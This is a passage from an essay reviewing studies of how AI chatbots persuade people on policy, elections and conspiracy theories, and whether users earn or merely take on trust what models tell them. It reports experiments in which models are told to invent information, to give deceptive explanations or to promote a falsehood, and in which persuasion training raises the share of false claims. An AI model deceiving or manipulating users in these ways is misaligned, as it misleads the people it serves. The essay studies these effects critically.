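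Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated how far someone could shift opinions by using every method together. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of AI model, prompt and training. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

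The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of asking for so many claims, and may not be what persuaded people. If a politician asks an aide for five facts in favour of a rent cap, he will probably get the five best. If he wants 25 within a minute, the aide will start to include weak and half-remembered ones. Something similar may happen with a language model.

Two results favour this explanation. In one condition, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, and persuasion did not rise and if anything fell slightly. But this was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 points higher than with the ordinary facts prompt. The researchers also compared conditions across the three experiments, holding the total number of claims constant, and found no sign that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion. "It's not like lies are more compelling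 than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

This is only mildly reassuring, because a false claim can do harm even if it persuades only about as well as a true one. The results are evidence against false claims being more persuasive, but they leave open whether false claims are equally persuasive or somewhat less so. To settle that, researchers would have to randomly assign the model to argue from true claims or false ones.

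### Three elections

People have no settled loyalty on most policy questions, such as a rent cap, so changing their minds about candidates during an election campaign looks harder. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for one candidate or the other.

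In the United States, the model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the model that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, though the samples were smaller, at 1,530 and 2,118 people. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that opponents of a candidate moved by up to 10 points. The US shifts may have been smaller because Americans already knew a lot about Trump. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less well.

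Rand told AFP that roughly one in ten people in Canada and Poland changed how they would vote. The net change after a single conversation was smaller, at least in Canada. The share of participants who said they would vote for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, rose by 5.0 percentage points after they talked to a model that supported him. The share for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 points when the model that supported him could use facts. Figures nearer to one in ten come from comparing people who talked to a model supporting one candidate with people who talked to a model supporting the other.

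The researchers also told some models to avoid facts and evidence. Polskie Radio reports that this cut the effect in Canada to less than half and that Poland showed a similar pattern. In stated votes, the gain for Poilievre fell from 7.2% to 2.5% without facts, but Lin and colleagues found no significant difference for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Votes are a cruder measure than a 100-point scale and may have missed real differences, since someone can warm to a candidate considerably and still vote for the other one.

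Taken alone, the AI's weaker effect when it argued without facts supports the hopeful view, because it suggests that participants were responding to evidence. Their views also shifted even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which supports the same view. But there was no comparison group that didn't know, so we can't tell how much the warning reduced the effect.

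But in all three countries, the models that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, Nature Asia reports, although the researchers had told every model to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". If a model has learned fewer good arguments for Poilievre than for Carney, it may start inventing claims sooner when asked to argue for Poilievre. The models may also have repeated claims from real campaigners, which may have been less accurate on one side. Whatever the cause, these errors would not cancel out if both campaigns used the same model.

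### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

An AI's ability to make many claims would be less of a concern if a well-prepared person could make as many. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI models against several groups of people in text conversations about ten British policy questions. Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

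The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the policy positions that everyone would argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, moved people 6.9 points, which was 5.9 fewer than the AI.

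The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any moment. Afterwards, the debaters made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could have been chance, and they still trailed the AI by about 4 points.

Restricting the AI to shorter, slower replies made more difference. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI replied almost at once with nearly 300. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

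Part of the AI's advantage may therefore come from producing text faster. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a canvasser could say about 240 words, close to the AI's 300, in the time a debater took to type 54. The experiments show that AI beats experts in text conversations between strangers, but the result might be different in spoken conversations or between friends.

In a final experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Others talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The influence can therefore extend from what people say to what they do,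 although giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy. The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months later.

### More claims than anyone can check

Participants in these experiments changed their minds when a model gave them what looked like evidence. They received about 37 claims in a conversation of around 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, which is too little time to look up a claim and judge its source. If people also cannot recognise a false claim when they read it, the model will persuade them whether or not its claims are true.

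People apparently cannot tell when an AI is giving them inaccurate claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly linked to how far their views moved. These correlations don't show what would happen if one replaced the false claims in a conversation with true ones. Across 13 conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, but the two numbers usually rise together and 13 is a small sample.

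Someone who can't check individual claims could still protect herself if she knew how often the model was wrong. Suppose Dana has no opinion on whether rent caps reduce homelessness, so that she thinks it 50% likely. The model tells her about a city where homelessness fell after a cap. If the story is true, she should become 80% confident. If it is made up, she has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. When she can't tell which, her confidence should be a weighted average:

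confidence = (chance the claim is true × 80%) + (chance the claim is false × 50%)

With a source that is right 99% of the time, this comes to just under 80%, so the source should move her by almost 30 points. With one that is right 62% of the time, like GPT-4o under the facts prompt, it comes to about 69%, a shift of 19 points. But Dana can't tell which source she is talking to, because both write fluently and she can't learn the error rate from the conversation. If she trusts every claim as much as she should trust one from the more accurate source, she will end up too confident.

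Suppose Dana still weighs all 25 of the model's claims, comes to support the rent cap, and remembers the five claims that struck her most. She can give her reasons, so she has earned her belief. If her five are typical of the 25, about two of them are false. She may repeat them to a friend who trusts her. Owen, who would have asked for a verdict and forgotten the details, would have passed on only the conclusion. So an earned belief can spread a model's errors further than an imposed one.

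We don't know whether people in these experiments weighed claims as carefully as Dana did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about its contents. People who reason in this last way are closer to deferring than to weighing evidence, even if the conversation gave them many reasons. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

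### Ignorance, selection and instruction

"Error" has so far covered several things that call for different remedies. Sometimes a model makes a false claim that nobody intended, because it has learned something wrong or has learned nothing on the subject and produces something plausible. The inaccurate claims in the election experiments were probably mostly of this kind, since the models had instructions to be truthful. More knowledge should help. Among the models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had trained for conversation in a uniform way, the larger ones were reliably more accurate. But in the second experiment, more than 30% of the claims by the very large GPT-4.5 were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5.

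Other errors come from selecting true claims in a way that misleads people. A model told to argue for a rent cap will describe the cities where caps seemed to work and leave out those where landlords stopped renting out homes. Any model told to argue for one side is likely to make this kind of error, but the accuracy figures in the policy and election studies don't capture it, because each claim is rated separately. Making the model more knowledgeable doesn't help, because it then has more true facts to select from. Hearing from a second model that argues the other side would help.

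Selection can also be slanted when nobody has asked for a slant. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 18 models vote 100 times each in a simulated contest between Joe Biden and Trump, and found that the models leaned towards Biden. They also studied how such models affect voters, and report that nearly 20% of initial Trump supporters reduced their support for him. Such a lean is harder to guard against than open advocacy, because a user who asks a general question has no reason to expect the answer to favour one side.

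Finally, someone may tell the model to promote a falsehood, as Costello, Pelrine and their co-authors did with conspiracy theories. The model's training may contain everything needed to refute the falsehood, so better fact-checking tools would not stop an operator who wants to spread it. The model can stop him by refusing, but whether it refuses depends on how its developer trained it.

The argument about unchecked claims applies to all of these sources of error, but not equally. If models become more accurate, they will make fewer errors from ignorance, and the argument will weaken for errors of that kind. Errors from selection and instruction depend on what people want from a model, so they could get worse as models become better at providing it.

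### The reply that most claims were accurate

Defenders of the hopeful view can point out that 81% of the claims in the policy experiments counted as accurate. Someone who talks to such a model hears far more truth than falsehood, and may come away better informed. AI models should also be compared with campaign leaflets, television advertisements and relatives with strong opinions, which also leave things out and mislead people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that some of their AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Voters are better off if one of the more accurate models replaces a misleading leaflet.

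Persuasion and accuracy also don't have to conflict. Among the uniformly trained models, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive. The reward model, which did reduce accuracy, had learned to predict only how far people's views would move, so its training didn't penalise false claims. A developer could train a reward model that also penalises falsehoods. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues didn't try this, so it is unclear how much persuasion would be lost, but the loss might be small if false claims really are no more persuasive than true ones.

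This is a good reply to the claim that skilled argument by AI must spread errors, but a weaker one to the worry that it often will. The 81% is an average over many models and prompts, whereas a campaign that wants votes would choose the most persuasive combination, where 30% of claims were inaccurate. A developer's good intentions would not necessarily prevent this, because people can download and adapt the smallest Llama model that gained from the reward model. Campaigns also rely mostly on slanted selection of facts, which would not lower any of these scores.

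The reply also shifts responsibility for accuracy away from the user. On the hopeful view, people protect themselves from bad arguments by assessing them. If participants can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, they have to rely on the developer who trained the model and the person who wrote its prompt. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and are unsure whether such safeguards can keep pace with the models' persuasive ability. A user who talks to a carefully made model may well end up with true beliefs and good reasons for them, but she can't learn from the conversation that the model was carefully made, because a careless model's arguments would have seemed just as convincing to her.

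## The view that an argument the user cannot check is taken on trust

Even if every claim a chatbot made were true, people who hold the third view would hesitate to say that users had earned the beliefs it gave them. A user may be able to follow an argument to its conclusion, but she usually has to take the premises on trust. On this view, Dana is closer to Owen than she seemed, because she took the chatbot's claim about the rod in the flag on trust.

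### An argument about steel

One belief mentioned earlier is that explosives brought down the Twin Towers because jet fuel can't melt steel. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees, a figure a debunking model can use against this belief.

Suppose Dana holds this belief and tells a chatbot why. The chatbot agrees with her about melting, but tells her that steel loses about half its strength by 1,100°F, according to the American Institute of Steel Construction, and that the fires in the towers were hotter than that. The steel only had to become too weak to hold the building up. Dana finds this convincing, and her rating drops from 80 to 30.

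She can judge some of this herself. She has seen a candle sag on a hot day without turning to liquid, so she knows that things can weaken before they melt. After reading the chatbot's argument, she can see that a fire too cool to melt steel might still bring down a building. She would be right to drop her old reason even if she thought the chatbot often lied.

But she can give up a bad reason for believing in explosives and still not know whether fire could have caused the collapse. To judge that, she needs to know how much strength steel loses at a given temperature and how hot the fires were. She can't measure either herself, so she has to trust the model about the figures and about whether the institute published them.

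She also has to trust the model not to have left out anything important, and in this case it did. The figure of one half depends on the temperature of the steel, which can be much lower than that of the fire. Builders usually insulate the steel in tall buildings to keep it cooler. Gewain, Iwankiw and Alfawakhiri (2003), in *Facts for Steel Buildings*, the institute's guide, write that fire alone had never brought down a high-rise with a protected steel frame. A well-read believer could use that fact to rebut the model's argument.

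The missing step is in *FAQs* (2011), by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that investigated the collapses. The planes knocked the insulation off much of the steel. The bare steel could then get as hot as the air, which reached about 1,800°F, a temperature at which steel keeps only about a tenth of its strength. NIST concluded that the towers would have stayed up without the loss of insulation and the fires on many floors.

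So the model's claims and conclusion were all true, but its argument had a gap. Dana didn't notice because she didn't know the steel had insulation. Rand's own version contains a small error that few of the newspaper's readers would have caught. He said the fires in the South Tower burned for over an hour, but by NIST's timeline the tower fell after 56 minutes. The error doesn't affect his argument, but most readers would have been no better able to notice one that did.

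### The same conversation with a false figure

Now suppose the chatbot's operator has told it to promote the theory. It tells Dana that, according to the same respectable institute, steel keeps 90% of its strength in fires like those in the towers. It adds that engineers design tall buildings to carry far more than their normal load, so losing a tenth of the steel's strength could not have brought the towers down. If the figure were right, this would be a fairly good argument, and Dana can follow it as easily as the true one. Again she feels that everything makes sense, but this time her rating rises from 80 to 90.

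Psychologists have found other reasons to be wary of that feeling. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices work. After trying, people generally rated their understanding lower. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil found that people who had just looked up explanations online felt better able to explain unrelated subjects. They seemed to mistake what they could look up for what they knew. Neither experiment involved a chatbot, but a clear reply from one could plausibly also lead people to overestimate what they understand. Researchers could test this by asking participants to write out the model's argument afterwards and mark the parts they could vouch for.

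For *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues had 67 people spend a month judging whether news headlines and their pictures were real, discussing them with a chatbot, and then judging new ones alone. Participants' accuracy rose by 21% with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study was small and the later items may have been harder, but there was no sign that a month of hearing good arguments had made people better at judging for themselves.

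### Four steps from argument to deference

The case for the third view goes like this:

1. A model's arguments depend on factual claims that the user cannot check during the conversation.
2. When she accepts such a claim, she does so because the model says so.
3. If she accepts a conclusion because of claims she took on someone's word, she has taken the conclusion on their word too.
4. So a user who changes her mind because of a model's argument has deferred to the model, even if she followed every step.

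Users can check some of what a model tells them. Dana could check the point about melting against her memory of the candle. Someone who believes in a plot because of a blurry video can rewatch the video after the model points out how little it shows. The third view is therefore weakest when the model relies on evidence the user already has and strongest when the model brings in new facts, as the most persuasive models in the policy experiments did.

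A study using questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, fits this pattern. LSAT questions generally contain all the facts needed to answer them, so a reader can check an explanation against the question. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who saw an AI's answer and explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer. The explanation made them more likely to accept the AI's correct answers (89.2% vs 62.5%) and to correct its wrong ones (47.5% vs 27.5%), though they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

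Users may also believe a claim partly because it fits what they already know. Anyone who has watched a blacksmith knows that heat softens steel, so Dana has some reason of her own to believe what the model says. But she can't tell from this whether steel at 1,100°F has lost a tenth of its strength or half. Background knowledge lets people reject wild claims, but they can still accept many false ones that sound plausible.

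The step from trusting the premises to trusting the conclusion is the most doubtful. Dana has learned that if steel loses half its strength at that temperature, the fire didn't need to melt it. She worked out that inference herself, and it holds even if the figure is wrong. So unlike Owen, who only asked for a verdict, she knows which fact to look up and what to reconsider if it turns out to be false.

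However, an argument with many premises can go wrong in many places. If a conclusion needs five claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A false claim would hardly matter if any one of the five were enough to establish the conclusion. The steel argument is more fragile because it fails if the figure is wrong, the fires were cooler, or the insulation stayed on.

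It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that the user takes the premises on trust but thinks for herself about what follows from them. The more the premises contribute to her belief, the less of it she has earned. She has to take little on trust in a mathematical proof but a great deal in the steel argument.

### Experiments with false explanations

False premises would be less of a worry if people could sense that they were false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, using GPT-3, a weak model by today's standards. 1,192 Americans each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each one true or false, and participants could change their rating. Some saw only the label, and others also saw a short explanation.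 About half of the feedback was deceptive.

A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. About 70% of the total effect therefore came from the verdict alone, which gave people no reasoning to evaluate.

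Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the difference may simply arise because honest feedback often agrees with what people already think, which leaves them less to change.

Participants were less persuaded by an explanation for a false headline if it would not have supported the verdict even if true. They could apparently judge the inference to some extent but missed the falsehood in the premises, as we would expect on the third view. People who trusted AI more were also swayed more by the false verdicts, and adding an explanation made no detectable difference to this. If explanations had given people reasons to use instead of trust, trust should have mattered less when an explanation was given.

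The paper contains an example of how easily a false premise gets past a reader. One of its illustrations labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and pairs it with an "honest" explanation that the box is matte black and a "deceptive" one that it is bright orange. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange. If the experiment used the same labels, the mistake affected the trivia data but not the results for headlines.

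The participants read only a sentence or two and couldn't argue back. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used newer models and longer explanations, but still no dialogue. They wanted users who could follow an explanation but not verify the answer, so they gave high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which. Participants accepted 57% of the answers when they saw no explanation and 66% when they saw one that argued for the answer.

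Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations are persuasive but not informative. Their figures support a more favourable view. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 75%, while their other figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 53% to about 58%. With 25 people in each group, the smaller change could easily be due to chance. But people who had read an explanation still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and their judgements were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

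### Everyone depends on other people's word

You know your date of birth because someone told you. Philosophers call this testimony, and nearly everything people know about history, medicine or distant countries depends on it. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think someone else does. If relying on others made a belief imposed rather than earned, physicists would have earned few of their beliefs about physics.

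This is a good answer to anyone who thinks trust always spoils a belief, but it leaves open when trust is reasonable, which philosophers disagree about. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think we need independent grounds for trusting a source, such as having found it right before. Their critics, who follow Thomas Reid, think we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it. Otherwise, a small child, who can't test her parents' honesty, could learn almost nothing from them. C. A. J. Coady adds in *Testimony* (1992) that adults, too, have tested only a tiny part of what others have told them.

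Reid's presumption works fairly well among people, who mostly say what they believe and have a reputation to lose. It is harder to apply to a model instructed to win an argument. If Dana knew about the instructions, she would have the kind of reason for doubt that Reid's followers accept. If she didn't, she might reasonably trust the model, but only because she didn't know an important fact about it.

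Elizabeth Fricker defends a position between the two in *Against Gullibility* (1994). In her view, listeners don't have to prove that a speaker is reliable, but they must watch for signs that he is insincere or incompetent. Judging by the experiments with champion debaters, people seem to be bad at spotting these signs in chatbots. Watching for them gives little protection to someone who can't detect them.

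### Checking the premise later

An argument does have an advantage over a verdict, because the user can look up its premises afterwards. If Dana opened the steel institute's guide, she would find that steel keeps about 50% of its strength at 1,100°F and about 20% at 1,300°F. Five minutes of searching would show her that the 90% figure is false. The guide also explains that insulated steel stays cooler than the fire, which might make her wonder about the towers.

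She would then be trusting the institute instead of the chatbot, which is an improvement because an organisation that promotes building with steel has no obvious motive to exaggerate how badly steel does in a fire. However, conspiracy theories often give believers reasons in advance to distrust the sources that could settle the matter. The account of the lost insulation comes from a federal agency, and someone who suspects the government of planting the explosives will not believe it.

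People rarely open the sources that chatbots cite. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of several chatbots in which ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but people clicked on only about 12% of them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who are already suspicious may be more likely to check. A citation that nobody opens can therefore make an answer more persuasive without making it more reliable.

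### Track records and second opinions

A source can earn trust, which is the basis of the track-record argument. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge AI advisers by their records. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed four questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5. It always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. The students found out the correct answer after each conversation.

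On a fifth question, the model argued against whatever the student had answered. It persuaded 95% of the students it had helped on all four earlier questions and 61% of those it had misled on all four. So the students did learn from its record, but most of those it had misled were still persuaded. The researchers had picked the question each student was least sure of, which partly explains the high figures. Students noticed that the misleading model was often wrong but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

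Participants learned even less in later experiments where nobody told them the correct answers. A model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Outside experiments, chatbot users often aren't told the correct answers either. They could rely on a record published by independent testers, but then they would need a reason to trust the testers.

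A good record also makes the next error more dangerous, because it gives people a sensible reason to trust the model. Among the students the model had always helped, 24 then heard it argue for a false answer, and 96% of them accepted that answer.

A second adviser can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two advisers each get one figure in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same figure 1% of the time. If both learned their figures from the same faulty source, both will be wrong 10% of the time. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may be closer to the second case.

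Having one model argue both sides is easier. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who read arguments for and against each answer accepted about 47% of the wrong answers and still accepted 68% of the correct ones. Those who read only arguments in favour accepted about 58% of the wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall gain in accuracy from showing people a model's arguments for both possible answers, although in an exploratory analysis the arguments helped when the model's own guess was wrong.

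When a single model argues both sides, it may repeat a false figure it has learned in both arguments, so Dana would need an independent source to catch the error. Arguing both sides is more useful for exposing omissions. The case for explosives would likely have included the point that insulated steel towers had never collapsed from fire alone, and answering it would have required telling Dana what the planes did to the insulation.

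## Whether the evidence or the speaker changes minds

If Dana changes her mind because she sees that steel weakens before it melts, the argument should work whoever she thinks is making it. If she changes it because a clever machine disagrees with her, the machine should be able to persuade her just by telling her she is wrong. Researchers have tested both predictions. Some removed the facts from the conversation, and others kept the facts but changed what participants believed about the speaker. The results support the hopeful view if the facts cause most of the persuasion, and the view that users take arguments on trust if the machine's authority does.

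### Eight versions of one conversation

In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed their debunking dialogue one feature at a time to see which features it needed. They randomly assigned 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to one of eight versions, all using GPT-4:

| Version | What the researchers changed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the model argues from evidence, as in 2024 | 333 |
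| No facts | The model tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning, but still says the theory is false | 129 |
| Inform only | The model gives facts and counterarguments, with instructions to inform people and not to persuade them | 127 |
| Concise | The model keeps its replies to about half the usual length | 137 |
| Disclosed aim | Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 132 |
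| Debate | Participants hear that they are entering a debate with the AI | 131 |
| Rating first | Participants rate the belief before they set out their evidence for it | 137 |
| Bare summary | The statement that participants rate leaves out the evidence they cited | 164 |

Only the version without facts weakened the effect substantially. In an earlier draft, which counted 1,297 participants, the researchers reported that this version had no detectable effect. They now say only that the effect was much smaller, and note that they changed two sentences of this version's instructions between two waves of recruitment. So it is unclear whether a model can persuade anyone without facts.

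The model without facts still told people that their theory was false, much like the chatbot that Owen consulted. If participants had mostly been deferring to the AI, its verdict alone should have kept most of its effect. It didn't, which is the best evidence so far that they were doing something else. However, a doctor who won't explain her diagnosis soon loses authority, and a model that avoids giving reasons may too. Removing the facts may therefore have weakened the AI's authority as well as its argument.

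The last two versions in the table test how the researchers measured belief. Suppose Dana rates the statement that explosives brought down the towers because jet fuel can't melt steel. She might lower her rating only because she concedes the point about melting, while still believing in the explosives. With the bare summary, she would rate only the claim about explosives. The effect held up, so most of the change probably did not come from such concessions.

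The other changes may have had effects too small for the experiment to detect. The researchers calculated that groups of about 150 people, compared with a baseline group of 350, would give them an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the persuasive effect. They would usually have missed a change that reduced that effect by a quarter.

A second experiment, with 903 people and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2, compared the full dialogue with a single message that answered the participant's reasons. The single message also lowered belief substantially. This fits the idea that evidence matters, but it removes part of the hopeful view's appeal, because people who read one message had no chance to object and get an answer. In the British policy experiments, conversation was more persuasive than a written message, though that message was only 200 words long.

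Participants' own accounts also suggest that the evidence persuaded them. In the first experiment, the researchers asked everyone whose rating had fallen what they had found persuasive. According to the earlier draft, they overwhelmingly mentioned the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. The researchers also had a language model rate the conversations for 16 persuasive strategies, and found that belief fell further where the AI relied more on factual argument. They found no such link for rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. But some theories are easier to refute than others, and a weaker theory both gives the model more facts to use and makes the believer easier to persuade.

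### Telling people what the model is for

In the disclosed-aim version, participants knew, at least roughly, that the model was instructed to argue against them, so its disagreement alone was not a good reason to lower their ratings. The conversation still lowered them, and the effect was not substantially smaller than without the disclosure.

Annie Duke, a cognitive psychologist and poker champion, had suggested that people were more open-minded with a chatbot because they had no human opponent to stand up to. Costello and his co-authors tested this popular explanation of their first results with a debate version of the experiment. Nautilus reports that participants were to try to convince the AI of their theory while it tried to convince them that they were wrong. The chatbot still persuaded people when it was an explicit opponent.

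These results count against the idea that people changed their minds because they thought the AI was impartial. They are weaker evidence that people examined what it told them. A customer who knows that a car salesman wants to sell her the car may still believe him about the mileage. Participants learned that the model's goal was to change their minds, which is different from learning that it might choose its facts selectively or get them wrong. Nautilus says participants apparently trusted the information regardless of the chatbot's intentions, as we would expect if the third view were right.

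### An expert, a trainee and a machine

Boissin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's persuasiveness depended on whom people thought they were talking to. Their 955 participants each had two rounds of conversation with the model about a conspiracy theory or some other belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific idea about disease. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and belief in the other claims by 5, with no significant difference between the labels. Having the model write in a more human style also made no detectable difference.

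The disguise worked only partly. Of the participants told that their partner was an expert, 45% later wrote about the partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. A bigger problem is that experts are also authorities, so someone who defers to chatbots and experts alike would move just as far under either label. The experiment therefore shows that the AI has no special authority, but participants may still have been deferring to it as they would to a human expert. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the result doesn't mean the source never matters. Her team plans to present the AI as an adversarial or untrustworthy source.

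Ballot and colleagues chose less prestigious human roles for the AI. Their 554 participants were Americans and Britons who had negative attitudes to the Covid vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. All of them debated the theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. A second copy of the model rewrote the replies for both groups to sound human, with occasional grammatical mistakes. The researchers also added delays and ran the study only during office hours.

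Belief fell by 12.9 points among people who thought they were talking to a human and by 7.1 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI. In a control group that chatted about the fire department, belief rose by 0.8 points. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would make the conversations more persuasive, since people might find a machine more neutral and less of a threat to their pride. But participants rated the AI as less neutral and more threatening.

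The gap between the two labels may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human. They had no reason to make a similar exclusion from the AI-label group. If those 87 had moved only as far as the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the average for the human label would drop to about 11 points, and if they hadn't moved at all, to under 9. People who don't suspect that they're talking to an AI may also be easier to persuade, as Ballot and colleagues acknowledge.

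Neither experiment suggests that people change their minds because the speaker is a machine. The argument still worked, perhaps even better, when the speaker was labeled a trainee social worker, who has little authority on virology. If that difference is real, the speaker matters in some other way. Participants' ratings of their partner's neutrality statistically accounted for more than half of the difference. But they gave those ratings after the conversation, so some may have judged their partner fair because they had come to agree with it.

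Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from those of Boissin's team. People may have grown warier of chatbots in the meantime, and they may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their health. The second reason seems to conflict with a standard psychological theory, which says that people pay more attention to arguments and less to speakers when a subject matters to them. Ballot's team responds that someone who badly wants to get a question right may treat the speaker's identity as further evidence.

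### A speaker accused of bias

A larger experiment fits that idea. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans each talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic claim they believed but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read a warning that the model's training data favoured sources on the other side of politics. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the opposing party.

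Without a warning, agreement with the claim fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. Among people who had agreed strongly, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more. They seem to have actively resisted the arguments rather than used the warning as an excuse not to think, which would probably have led them to write less.

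So the speaker matters, although most of the effect remained when the speaker's honesty was attacked. *Just the facts* could easily have missed a reduction of this size (28%), because with 132 people in its disclosed-aim group, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting one.

People who can't check a fact should care who supplies it, so we can't attribute the surviving 72% to the evidence and the missing 28% to deference. In the earlier rent cap example, Dana's confidence shifted in proportion to the chance that the model's claim was true. If she had been 99% sure of what ChatGPT told her and a warning reduced this to 71%, her views should move 28% less, and she could be weighing the evidence correctly in both cases.

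The same reasoning makes a null result harder to interpret. If participants change their minds by the same amount however the speaker is labeled, they may have been persuaded by points they could judge for themselves, as Dana was by the comparison with the candle. Or they may instead have accepted every figure without asking where it came from, which would be worse than taking the speaker into account.

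### A chatbot that asks questions

All these models supplied facts that users had to decide whether to believe. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that supplied none. In street epistemology, the questioner doesn't argue against people's beliefs, but asks how they came to believe something and whether that is a reliable way of finding out.

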